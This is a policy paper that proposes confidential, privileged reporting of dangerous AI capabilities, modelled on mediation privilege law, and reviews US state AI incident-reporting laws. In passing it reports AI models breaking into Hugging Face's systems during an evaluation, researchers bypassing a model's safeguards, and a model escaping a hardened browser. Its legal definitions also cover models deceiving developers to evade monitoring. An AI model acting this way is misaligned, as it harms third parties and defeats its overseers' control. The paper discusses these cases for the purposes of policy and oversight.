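# Confidential Reporting of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Mediation Law as a Model

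## Why an AI developer might report in confidence, and what mediation offers as a model

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a test reveals such an ability, the company can publish the result, keep quiet, or tell the government privately. In 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promptly and privately told the US government that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December and are withholding their methods (Anthropic, 2026). The statement describes close consultation over what to disclose and when, but mentions no legal promise of secrecy.

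A confidential report, in the strict sense, is one that a developer makes under a promise of secrecy. Mediation law already protects the secrecy of what people say candidly, except in a few dangerous cases. A similar rule for AI would let developers report in confidence and require wider disclosure only above a defined level of harm.

### What mediation protects

A mediator is a neutral person who helps people in a dispute negotiate a settlement. The mediator cannot impose a decision, so if the parties don't agree, the dispute continues, often in court. They are more likely to agree if they talk openly about what happened and what they would accept, but doing so is risky. If a builder admits in mediation that the crew rushed the foundations and the talks then fail, the homeowner could use that admission in court.

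This is why American states protect mediation communications, which are statements made in a mediation or for its purposes. The Uniform Mediation Act is a model statute that states can adopt. Its drafters, whose notes the Maine Legislature reproduces, argue that participants will speak frankly only if they know that nobody will use their words against them in later proceedings. When the Act was drafted, state legislatures had already enacted more than 250 mediation privilege statutes, which is good evidence that lawmakers believe the argument but weaker evidence that it is true. The drafters cite legal scholarship in support and also refer readers to two critics.

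The protection comes in two forms. Confidentiality is a duty not to reveal information to others. Privilege, which is narrower, is a right to keep a communication out of evidence and to refuse to reveal it in legal proceedings. If the mediator tells a newspaper what the builder said, the builder can sue for breach of confidentiality. But the mediator's promise is no defence against a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from the homeowner's lawyer, because a private agreement cannot override a court's power to compel testimony.

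The drafters say that gap is the only reason a statute is necessary. Outside the courtroom, the Act leaves secrecy largely to the participants. Mediation communications are confidential "to the extent agreed by the parties" or as other law provides (quoted in Hayes, 2009, *The Uniform Mediation Act and Confidentiality*).

An AI reporting scheme would have the same gap. Even if an agency signed a non-disclosure agreement with a developer and honoured it, a plaintiff suing the developer could still subpoena the report. Preventing that would require legislation.

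Nearly all the state mediation statutes also limit the privilege. Typical exceptions cover threats of violence, the planning of crime and some evidence of abuse. In the Maine Legislature's text, the drafters defend these limits on the ground that they matter only rarely, but that secrecy in those cases could produce grave injustice. They add that exceptions need not reduce candour much, because people who know the limits in advance can adjust their conduct. A party who cannot prove an oral agreement in court, for instance, can get it in writing. This argument is less reassuring for AI developers, because a company that knows certain findings will not stay secret can adjust by not running the tests that might produce them.

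### What a capability test finds

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, usually from a developer's own tests, that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. OpenAI's testing of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is a clear example. The company has a Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook that sets levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

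- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before.

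OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the fuller evaluation, which combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because that score may partly reflect exposure to those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on it. In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

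Twenty-five days separated "cannot rule out" from "meets". Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to say which of those two judgements starts the clock.

A finding of this kind differs from three other things that people report about AI systems, one of which is an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). That incident had a victim and a trail of more than 17,000 recorded events, and the Astra finding had neither.

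A software flaw is different again, because a maintainer can fix it with a patch. While working through the newer benchmark, Astra discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Patching those flaws would not remove the model's ability to find others.

A user who tells a chatbot about a plan to poison a reservoir gives evidence of their intentions, and this is the closest match to the threats excluded from protection under mediation law. A capability finding identifies no such person or plan. Legislators wrote the mediation exceptions largely with ill-intentioned speakers in mind, but a developer reporting a test result intends no harm. A threshold for AI therefore has to rest on how dangerous the capability is, and mediation law is little help in measuring that.

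### What a developer may fear, and what silence costs

A written report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Their paper covers reports that outside researchers send to developers about ways to get around a model's safeguards. The worry should be greater for a report the developer writes itself, because it shows what the company knew and when.

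A report can also leak. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. It reports that developers worry about poor security outside their own organisations, which could expose their trade secrets and damage their reputation. A leak to attackers would be worse for everyone else, because it would show the attackers what to look for. The paper also notes that a person who prompts a model to infer classified nuclear information may face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act. Sometimes the only way to confirm a capability is to commit a crime, such as making a controlled substance to see whether the model's design works.

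The third fear is that a report will bring new restrictions, and events in June 2026, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), gave it some support. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

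Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a cyber lawyer who asked why any developer would now want to collaborate with the government. This is one anonymous opinion, and the episode supports it only in part. The report behind the suspension came from another company's researchers, so the episode shows how fast information about a model can lead to a restriction, but not how the government would treat a developer that came forward on its own. Anthropic itself was describing close work with the government by December.

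*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that information-sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, competitive loss or liability. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These developers would benefit from legal protection, so their word alone does not establish that these fears matter. Fear also does not always keep developers silent. OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of reaching its first conclusion.

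It could do so, perhaps, because the announcement contained nothing that an attacker could use. In the cryptographic findings, however, the method itself was the danger, and the public-interest case for secrecy seems strongest for findings of that type. Protecting a developer from lawsuits needs a separate justification.

When a developer stays silent, the public mainly loses time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. An authority that learned of such a model at the start could use those weeks to act as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, by strengthening vulnerable infrastructure, finding out whether other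 developers' models have the same ability, or having the developer guard the model better against theft.

They also imagine a developer who discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to a government coordinator. Federal agencies verify the result and then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. When a hostile state builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. They chose a favorable outcome, which depends on the state not already having the capability and on the agencies being able to act. If either condition fails, reporting helps much less.

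### The proposal and its two thresholds

Under the proposal, a developer whose finding reaches a *reporting threshold* must tell a *receiving body*, an authority or intermediary named by law. The report is confidential, so the receiving body may not reveal it, and privileged, so nobody can demand it or use it as evidence in legal proceedings. A *use limit* restricts what the receiving body and others may do with the report, for example by barring them from using it to penalise the developer. If the danger reaches a higher level, the *disclosure threshold*, *onward disclosure* of the report's content to other agencies, those at risk or the public becomes compulsory despite the report's confidentiality.

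"Mandatory disclosure above a threshold" could describe either of the two thresholds, so they are easy to confuse. It might mean that the developer has to tell the authority, or that someone has to tell everyone else who needs to know.

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on biology. In March, the tests show that the model gives trained biologists substantial help in altering a dangerous virus. This meets the law's reporting threshold, so the developer tells the receiving body, which keeps the report secret while its experts study it. In May, further tests show that people with no training can use the model to get orders for dangerous DNA past the screening at most DNA manufacturers. This crosses the disclosure threshold. The receiving body must now warn those manufacturers because they can fix the screening, though it need not tell them how to reproduce the result.

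The reporting threshold gave the authority two months to prepare, because it would have heard nothing in March under a disclosure threshold alone. The DNA companies would still not have been warned in May if the law had no disclosure threshold.

No published proposal appears to use mediation as its model, so the analogy is still untested. The closest proposal is the scheme by O'Brien and colleagues, which borrows loosely from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the cybersecurity practice of reporting a software flaw privately so that there is time to fix it before the public learns of it. Mediation is an appealing model because mediation statutes already contain enforceable rules about when a candid statement cannot be used against the speaker and when that protection ends.

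The most obvious difficulty with the comparison to mediation is that the government agency receiving a developer's report may also be able to take the AI model off the market. A mediator has no power to impose an outcome on the parties, and the drafters' notes in the Maine Legislature's text list several states that forbid mediators from passing on what they hear to a judge or official who could affect the decision.

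## What mediation law keeps secret and where the exceptions begin

The ban on telling the decision-maker is in section 7 of the Uniform Mediation Act. Section 4 creates the privilege, section 5 governs how people give it up or lose it, section 6 contains the exceptions, and section 8 covers secrecy outside legal proceedings. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for the American states, finished the Act in 2001. Connecticut became the thirteenth state to adopt it in October 2025, and the District of Columbia has adopted it too, according to the National Law Review's *Connecticut to Become Thirteenth State to Adopt Uniform Mediation Act* (2025). Maine is not among them, although its Legislature printed the text and the drafters' notes with a bill of its own. The remaining states have their own rules, some of which protect more than the Act does.

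The Act applies when a court or agency sends people to mediation, when the parties and the mediator agree in writing that their talks will be privileged, or when the mediator publicly offers mediation as a service. It does not apply if the mediator is a judge who might later rule on the case. Commentators whom the drafters cite worry that people cannot negotiate freely in front of someone who may decide against them.

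### Who can keep a statement out of evidence

The parties hold the strongest privilege. In the dispute over the foundations, the builder and the homeowner can each refuse to testify about what happened in the talks and can stop anyone else from testifying about what was said there. The mediator can also refuse to testify, but can block other people's evidence only if it concerns the mediator's own words. An engineer who came along to advise the builder can block only evidence of what the engineer said.

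The drafters gave the strongest privilege to the people whose candour matters most. They gave mediators a privilege partly because a mediator who testifies against one party will look biased to future parties. The privilege applies in courts, agency hearings, arbitrations and legislative hearings.

It covers communications and not the facts behind them. The builder's admission stays out of court, but the homeowner can still pay a surveyor to dig up the foundations, and can subpoena a foreman whose name came up only in the mediation. Documents follow the same logic. The drafters take the example of a tax return that someone brings to a divorce mediation. The return itself is not privileged, because it existed for other reasons. A note that someone writes on it to explain a point to the other side is privileged, and so is a memorandum that a party prepares for the mediator. (The raw logs of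 an AI capability test would resemble the tax return, and a report based on them would resemble the memorandum.)

### Giving up the privilege, or losing it

Under section 5, a waiver of the privilege must be express and made either in a record or aloud during a legal proceeding. All the parties must agree to it. The mediator must also agree if the evidence concerns the mediator's words or would come from the mediator. An outside participant must agree before anyone can give evidence of that participant's statements.

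Many other privileges, including the one between lawyer and client, can lapse through careless conduct. The drafters rejected that rule for mediation. People often talk to friends and relatives about a mediation, and the drafters did not want anyone to lose protection by chatting with a neighbour.

That left a loophole. The homeowner could tell the court that the builder admitted shredding the inspection records, then invoke the privilege to stop the builder from giving his own account of the conversation. Section 5(b) prevents this. A person who harms someone else's case by revealing a mediation communication loses the privilege, but only as far as the other person needs to reply fairly.

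Section 5(c) is harsher, because anyone who intentionally uses a mediation to plan or commit a crime, or to conceal an ongoing one, loses the privilege for the whole mediation. The drafters had in mind gang members who meet to arrange a drug deal and later call the meeting a mediation. Under section 9, a mediator who hides a conflict of interest also loses their privilege, but the parties keep theirs.

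### The exceptions for threats, crimes and abuse

Section 6(a) lists seven kinds of communication that are not privileged. Four have little to do with danger. They cover signed agreements, communications open to the public, malpractice claims against the mediator, and misconduct claims against other participants, such as a party's lawyer.

The exception for public communications matters here because a confidential report would sit in a government file. Under Illinois's *Uniform Mediation Act*, a communication is not privileged if the public can obtain it through the state's Freedom of Information Act. New Jersey's *Uniform Mediation Act*, by contrast, provides that a mediation communication is not a public record.

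The exception for threats covers a threat or stated plan to physically hurt someone or commit a violent crime, and it applies only to those words. If the builder says he will break the homeowner's legs, a prosecutor can use that sentence, but the admission about the foundations stays privileged. The drafters kept the exception narrow because people say such things in anger without meaning them. Even so, the text does not require the threat to be credible, imminent or aimed at a named person. Some states require more. Oregon's statute, as the drafters summarise it, requires a threat of substantial bodily injury to a specific person.

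The exception for crime applies to a communication that someone intentionally uses to plan, attempt or commit a crime, or to conceal an ongoing one. Unlike section 5(c), it applies when the mediation is genuine, and it removes protection only from the criminal part.

Admissions of past crimes remain privileged. Discussions of fraud that would not also be a crime are privileged too, because civil disputes often involve fraud allegations and mediation has to be able to deal with them. The drafters considered another exception for a party who admits to past conduct that suggests they will do the same again, but rejected it, reasoning that the other parties could already warn people.

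The word "intentionally" also matters. Suppose the builder's firm is still dumping waste illegally, and he admits this in mediation because he wants help stopping. He has revealed an ongoing crime but probably hasn't used the mediation to conceal one, so his statement seems to stay privileged under the exception's wording. If he offers the homeowner money to keep quiet about the dumping, the offer loses protection, even though the danger to the river is the same.

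The exception for evidence of abuse, neglect, abandonment or exploitation applies only in a proceeding to which a child or adult protective services agency is a party. The drafters give the example of a husband who admits, while mediating a divorce, that he has sexually abused a child. The agency can use his admission in a case to protect the child, but his wife cannot use it in the divorce. The drafters thought the need for evidence was greater in cases meant to stop the harm, and that in other cases protecting candour in mediation should take priority.

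This exception is itself limited, because many child protection agencies run mediation programmes and want families to speak freely in them. States can choose between two versions of the limit. One preserves the privilege if a court referred the case to mediation and a public agency took part, and the other preserves it whenever a public agency took part. Some mediators of such cases objected, because their testimony may be needed to keep a vulnerable person safe.

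### The closed-hearing test

The exceptions in section 6(a) apply automatically. Section 6(b) leaves the decision to a judge, an agency or an arbitrator, who first hears the arguments in a closed hearing, so that the dispute over secrecy does not itself reveal the secret. Whoever wants the evidence must show that:

- it is not otherwise available;
- the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in protecting confidentiality;
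- it is for use either in a felony case (or a misdemeanour case, if the state so chooses) or in a dispute over whether a contract that came out of the mediation is valid.

The drafters illustrate the contract branch with a Texas case. A man with a history of heart trouble said he had asked to leave a mediation because of chest pains and the mediator had refused. He wanted to use this to show he had signed the settlement under duress. Under section 6(b) he could try to prove that, though section 6(c) would let the mediator decline to testify.

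The drafters found the exception for felony cases harder to settle. Many courts run programmes in which offenders meet their victims, and few offenders will talk if a prosecutor can use their words. But missing evidence can do the most damage in a criminal trial, where it can lead to an innocent person being convicted or a guilty one going free. The drafters left courts to weigh these concerns case by case and gave prosecution and defence the same access to the evidence. They also expected courts to sometimes order disclosure regardless of the statute, because a defendant may have a constitutional right to the evidence.

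When an exception does apply, section 6(d) limits the damage. Only the necessary part of the communication comes in, and only for that purpose.

Section 6(a) gives a speaker more certainty than section 6(b). Someone who reads 6(a) can know before speaking that a threat will not be privileged, but nobody can know in advance how a judge will weigh the need for a particular statement under 6(b) in a future felony trial. The advantage of the closed hearing under 6(b) is that it handles unforeseen cases better than a list of exceptions can. A later section examines the evidence on how much this kind of uncertainty makes people less candid.

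### What the mediator may tell, and to whom

Section 7 bars the mediator from making any report, assessment, evaluation, recommendation or finding about the mediation to a court, agency or other authority that may rule on the dispute. If the mediator makes one anyway, the authority may not consider it. The mediator may tell the judge that the builder left after five minutes, but not that he negotiated in bad faith.

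The mediator may make three kinds of disclosure. They may disclose whether the mediation took place, who attended and whether the parties settled. They may disclose communications that fall within section 6, so even the judge in the case can hear about a threat. And they may report evidence of abuse or neglect to the public agency responsible for protecting the victim.

Section 7 restricts only what the mediator tells people with power over the dispute. It does not restrict the parties or stop a mediator in a civil case from reporting threatened harm to the police. The drafters added the permission to report abuse to reassure the public, though they thought the Act already implied it. New Jersey left the permission out when it adopted the Act, but on the drafters' reading the omission changes little.

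### Secrecy outside the courtroom

Section 8 leaves secrecy outside legal proceedings to the participants and to other state law. If the participants have not agreed to secrecy and no other law requires it, the homeowner can tell her friends everything that was said in the mediation.

Several drafts had prohibited disclosure to outsiders, and each needed a list of exceptions for training mediators, evaluating court programmes, and reporting threats to the police and abuse to public agencies. Every draft brought more requests for exceptions, many of them reasonable. The drafters then tried a shorter list and let judges prevent "manifest injustice" case by case, but mediators and bar committees objected. The drafters also worried about exposing ordinary people to lawsuits for discussing a mediation with their families. In the end they dropped the prohibition and left the matter to agreement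 between the parties.

This history is a warning to anyone who wants to write a general duty of secrecy with a complete list of exceptions. It may be less discouraging for AI, where nobody would be sued for talking to a sister because the duty would bind only a small number of officials and companies with lawyers.

A confidentiality agreement also has limits. It generally binds only those who sign it, public records laws override it, and a court may refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. It is subject to any state rule that permits or requires a mediator to speak when someone faces death or serious injury. The drafters compare this to a therapist's duty to warn a patient's intended victim, which California's courts recognised in 1976.

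### Withdrawing protection, permitting disclosure, requiring it

Lawyers call all of these rules exceptions, but they do three different things. A rule that *withdraws protection* removes the privilege, so a court can admit the communication and compel a witness to describe it, but nobody has to volunteer the information. A rule that *permits disclosure* lifts a person's duty of silence and lets them decide whether to speak. A rule that *requires disclosure* obliges them to speak.

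The threat exception removes the privilege from threats made in mediation. Suppose the builder threatened the homeowner during a session. Even without the exception, she could leave the room and call the police at once, because the privilege applies only in legal proceedings. The Act's drafters write that it "would not prevent a party from calling the police, or warning someone in danger". The exception matters at trial, where it stops the builder from using the privilege to block her testimony about the threat.

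The Act does not oblige her to call anyone in either case. The mediator may report the threat but has no duty under the Act to do so. Mediation law's treatment of threatened crime is therefore a precedent for letting courts hear about a danger after someone has chosen to reveal it, not for compulsory disclosure.

State law, rather than the Act, determines whether a mediator must report suspected child abuse. Every American state requires certain people, typically teachers, doctors and social workers, to report it to the authorities, and some states extend the duty to everyone. The Act leaves these laws in place, and its drafting notes treat reporting duties as independent of the privilege. The notes also cite a Utah divorce statute under which the mediator "shall report" abuse and an Arizona statute that rejects disclosure.

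Reporting laws of this kind have several provisions that the threat exception lacks. They name who must report and to which agency, and they set the level of suspicion that triggers the duty, usually well short of proof. They also commonly protect people who report in good faith from being sued and punish those who knowingly fail to report.

A compulsory rule for AI needs those same parts, so it resembles the abuse rules more than the threatened-crime rule. The closest parallel is with onward disclosure. A mediator who learns of abuse in confidence and must tell a protection agency is in much the same position as a receiving body that learns of a grave danger in confidence and must warn those at risk. The parallel with the developer's own duty to report is looser, because mandatory reporters usually pass on suspicions about someone else, while a developer would be reporting on its own product.

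### Wider and narrower exceptions in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

New Jersey adopted the Uniform Act but widened the exception for threats. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exceptions to privilege* (2023), a threat or plan to commit a crime loses protection whether or not the crime is violent. If the builder threatens to empty the homeowner's bank account, his words are admissible in New Jersey. Under the uniform text they would be privileged, unless he was using the mediation to plan the theft. The change extends the exception to economic and computer crime, but also to minor offences.

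Pennsylvania's own statute, which FindLaw publishes in full, withdraws protection from threats of bodily injury, threats of property damage serious enough to be a felony, and conduct in the session that directly injures someone. Each of these exceptions applies only in criminal matters, and only to words or acts that are relevant as evidence there. On that wording, no one could use a threat as evidence in a purely civil case. The statute has no general exception for planning a crime and none for abuse, though it allows evidence of fraud that produced the settlement.

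A Pennsylvania court had to apply this statute when the state's attorney general sued a mediation business, alleging that its owner was practising law without a licence, and demanded its client files. The business claimed that about 4,000 pages were privileged. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. The Baroness Consulting and Mediation, LLC* (McCullough, 2025), the appeal court ruled that privilege did not cover financial records that existed independently of the mediations, the business's bills, the names of its clients or the court papers it had drafted for them.

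The outcome was different for settlement documents. The trial judge had ordered the business to hand them over, reasoning that a privilege should not shield unlawful activity, but the appeal court set that part of the order aside. It held that a settlement document is privileged if it has a sufficient connection to the mediator's work, and sent the documents back for the trial judge to examine on that basis. McCullough also noted that the Uniform Act has an exception for complaints against mediators, which Pennsylvania has not adopted.

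In this case, the privilege protected much less than the business had claimed, since most of the disputed categories were ordinary records. But where it did apply, the court would not set it aside merely because the attorney general alleged wrongdoing. A legislature that wants regulators to see privileged material therefore has to provide for that access by statute.

### California's near-absolute rule

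California protects mediation more strongly than almost any other state, at least in civil cases. Section 1119 of the California Evidence Code makes anything said for the purposes of a mediation inadmissible in any "noncriminal proceeding". Section 1121 bars courts from considering a mediator's report unless all the parties agree, or the law requires the report and it states only whether they settled.

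The state's Supreme Court considered the rule in a dispute over construction defects in a 65-unit condominium complex. The trial court had appointed a retired judge both to mediate and to rule on requests for evidence. The homeowners' association brought nine experts to the first of five days of mediation. The developers' lawyer arrived half an hour late and brought none, and the mediator cancelled the remaining sessions. He then reported to the trial court that the lawyer had used "obstructive bad faith tactics", and the court ordered the developers and their lawyer to pay a penalty.

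An intermediate court thought the mediator should be able to report such behaviour, in neutral terms and with no more detail than necessary. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding in *Foxgate Homeowners' Assn. v. Bramalea California, Inc.* (Baxter, 2001) that there are "no exceptions" to the confidentiality of mediation communications beyond those in the statutes. A party may tell the court how someone behaved, but not what anyone said, and the mediator may report neither.

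Ten years later, in *Cassel v. Super. Ct* (2011), the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a client's malpractice suit against his own lawyers. Michael Cassel had agreed with them that he would accept no less than $2 million to settle a dispute over a clothing label, but after 14 hours of mediation he signed for $1.25 million. He alleged that the lawyers had worn him down with threats and false promises, and had even followed him to the bathroom to keep up the pressure. His evidence was what they had said to him in private, away from the mediator and the other side. The court held that he could not use it, because the conversations were for the purposes of a mediation. It would depart from the statute only where applying it would violate due process or produce absurd results, and it found that this case was not extreme enough.

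California's Section 1119 does not apply in criminal proceedings, so a prosecutor can use a threat made in mediation as evidence without needing an exception for threats. The limits of confidentiality in California therefore depend on the type of proceeding, while under the Uniform Act they depend mainly on what the person said.

Ron Kelly, a mediator who observed the drafting of the Act, compared the two systems in *Coming to Your State Soon?* (2002) and worried that the Act might weaken protection in states like California. The American Bar Association's dispute resolution section replied that the Act was meant to give a minimum of protection to states that had none. The *Cassel* decision suggests a drawback of the stronger version. A rule meant to help people talk to their opponents deprived a man of his evidence against his own advisers, and the court could only point to the legislature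 for a remedy.

### The federal balancing test

Congress wrote a different rule for disputes that involve federal agencies. Section 574 of title 5 of the United States Code forbids a neutral, meaning a mediator or someone in a similar role, to disclose confidential communications voluntarily, and it also protects the neutral from being forced to. Under section 574(a)(4), that protection ends if a court determines that disclosure is necessary to:

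- "prevent a manifest injustice";
- "help establish a violation of law"; or
- "prevent harm to the public health or safety".

Disclosure must be necessary, and the need must also be "of sufficient magnitude in the particular case to outweigh" the integrity of dispute resolution proceedings in general. The statute requires the court to weigh that need against the loss of confidence among future parties that their communications will stay confidential.

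The Uniform Act's closed-hearing test depends on whether the evidence is needed in a felony trial or a contract case. The federal test, however, can apply before any trial. Its public-safety ground requires neither a crime nor bad intentions on the speaker's part, so a well-meaning person's dangerous discovery would qualify if the harm were large enough. The Uniform Act's commentary cites this ground when discussing a mediator who wants a judge's approval before revealing a threat to someone's life.

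Read literally, the statute requires a neutral who wants to give a warning on this ground to go to court first, which could take too long in an emergency. The test also gives a judge very little guidance on weighing a specific danger against a general loss of confidence that nobody can measure.

### Europe and Australia

Article 7 of the European Union's 2008 Mediation Directive sets a minimum level of confidentiality for mediation in cross-border civil and commercial disputes. Unless the parties agree otherwise, member states must ensure that courts and arbitrators in such cases cannot compel mediators, or the people who administer a mediation, to give evidence about it. The exceptions are when evidence is necessary to carry out or enforce the settlement, and when "overriding considerations of public policy" demand it. The Directive's main examples of such considerations are protecting the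 best interests of children and preventing harm to a person's physical or psychological integrity.

As with the federal test, the danger need not come from a crime. But the article only allows a court to compel the mediator to give evidence. It does not forbid the parties to talk or require anyone to give a warning, and member states may protect mediation more strictly.

Australia's Family Law Act 1975 is the clearest of these statutes about what a person has to do. Section 10H requires practitioners who mediate family disputes to keep communications confidential, with two kinds of exception. A practitioner *must* disclose a communication if they reasonably believe this is necessary to comply with another law, such as section 67ZA of the same Act, which requires a practitioner with reasonable grounds to suspect child abuse to notify a child welfare authority. A practitioner *may* disclose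 a communication if they reasonably believe this is necessary for certain other purposes, including protecting a child from harm, preventing or lessening "a serious and imminent threat" to someone's life, health or property, and reporting or preventing a violent offence.

A separate section, 10J, makes what people say in family mediation inadmissible in court, apart from some admissions and disclosures of child abuse. Under section 10H, a communication does not become admissible just because the practitioner was required or allowed to disclose it. An Australian mediator who hears a credible threat can therefore warn the police, but the threat remains inadmissible in court.

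The Australian arrangement is nearly the reverse of the American threat exception, which allows a threat to be used as evidence in court but doesn't ensure that anyone is warned. It looks like the better starting point for a scheme meant to get warnings to people in time without making the person who speaks up easier to sue. Its drawback is that a later court may have to do without the most direct evidence of what someone knew.

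The table sets out what each rule does. A court order to testify does not count here as requiring disclosure.

| Rule | Withdraws protection? | Permits disclosure? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Act: threat of injury or violent crime | Yes, for the threatening words | Yes, the mediator may tell even the court | No |
| Uniform Act: planning or concealing a crime | Yes, for the criminal part, or for the whole mediation if it was a cover | Yes, the mediator may tell even the court | No |
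| Uniform Act: abuse or neglect | Yes, in cases to which a protection agency is a party | Yes, the mediator may tell the agency | No |
| Uniform Act: closed-hearing test | Yes, if the judge finds sufficient need | Only within the limits the judge sets | No |
| State child-abuse reporting laws | Not by themselves | Yes, in order to report | Yes, for the people each law covers |
| New Jersey: threat of any crime | Yes | Yes, the mediator may tell even the court | No |
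| Pennsylvania: threat of injury or felony property damage | Yes, as evidence in a criminal matter | No separate rule | No |
| California: criminal proceedings | Yes, section 1119 does not apply | No separate rule | No |
| US federal test, 5 USC 574(a)(4) | Yes, after a court's finding | Yes, after the same finding | No |
| EU Mediation Directive, Article 7 | Yes, courts may compel the mediator's evidence | Left to national law | Left to national law |
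| Australia, section 10H | No, section 10J governs evidence separately | Yes, for serious and imminent threats and other listed purposes | Yes, where another law demands it |

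## What AI developers must already report and how far it stays secret

No law that already requires AI developers to report to a government creates a privilege like the one in mediation. These laws keep reports from the public but not from the courts, and most of the duties begin only after something has gone wrong. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only such American state law in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union has its own rules, and some reporting is voluntary.

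### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two definitions.

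Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A start-up with a very capable model must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

The event that triggers a report is a *critical safety incident*, and that term depends on another, *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

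- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition's clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks without human supervision. It therefore seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs a model that does nearly all the work, however many people the attack could hurt.

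A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

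Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has come to harm, and even that clause concerns something a model did rather than something it is able to do. If thieves copied the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, the theft would not be a critical safety incident unless it led to an injury. (A later section applies the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion.)

California's legislators apparently hoped incident reporting would cover dangerous new capabilities, since they wrote in the bill's opening findings that it helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But under the bill's definition of an incident, a company can discover such a capability in a test without having an incident to report.

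An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill had a wider reporting trigger than the amended law, which uses California's definition. The earlier version covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. These included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An alarming test result would not have been enough by itself, because the bill still required an event of a listed kind.

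Illinois copied the definition of catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two states' definitions. Any flaw in the definition therefore affects all three laws.

### Deadlines and recipients

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats that deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and developers must report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. The report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

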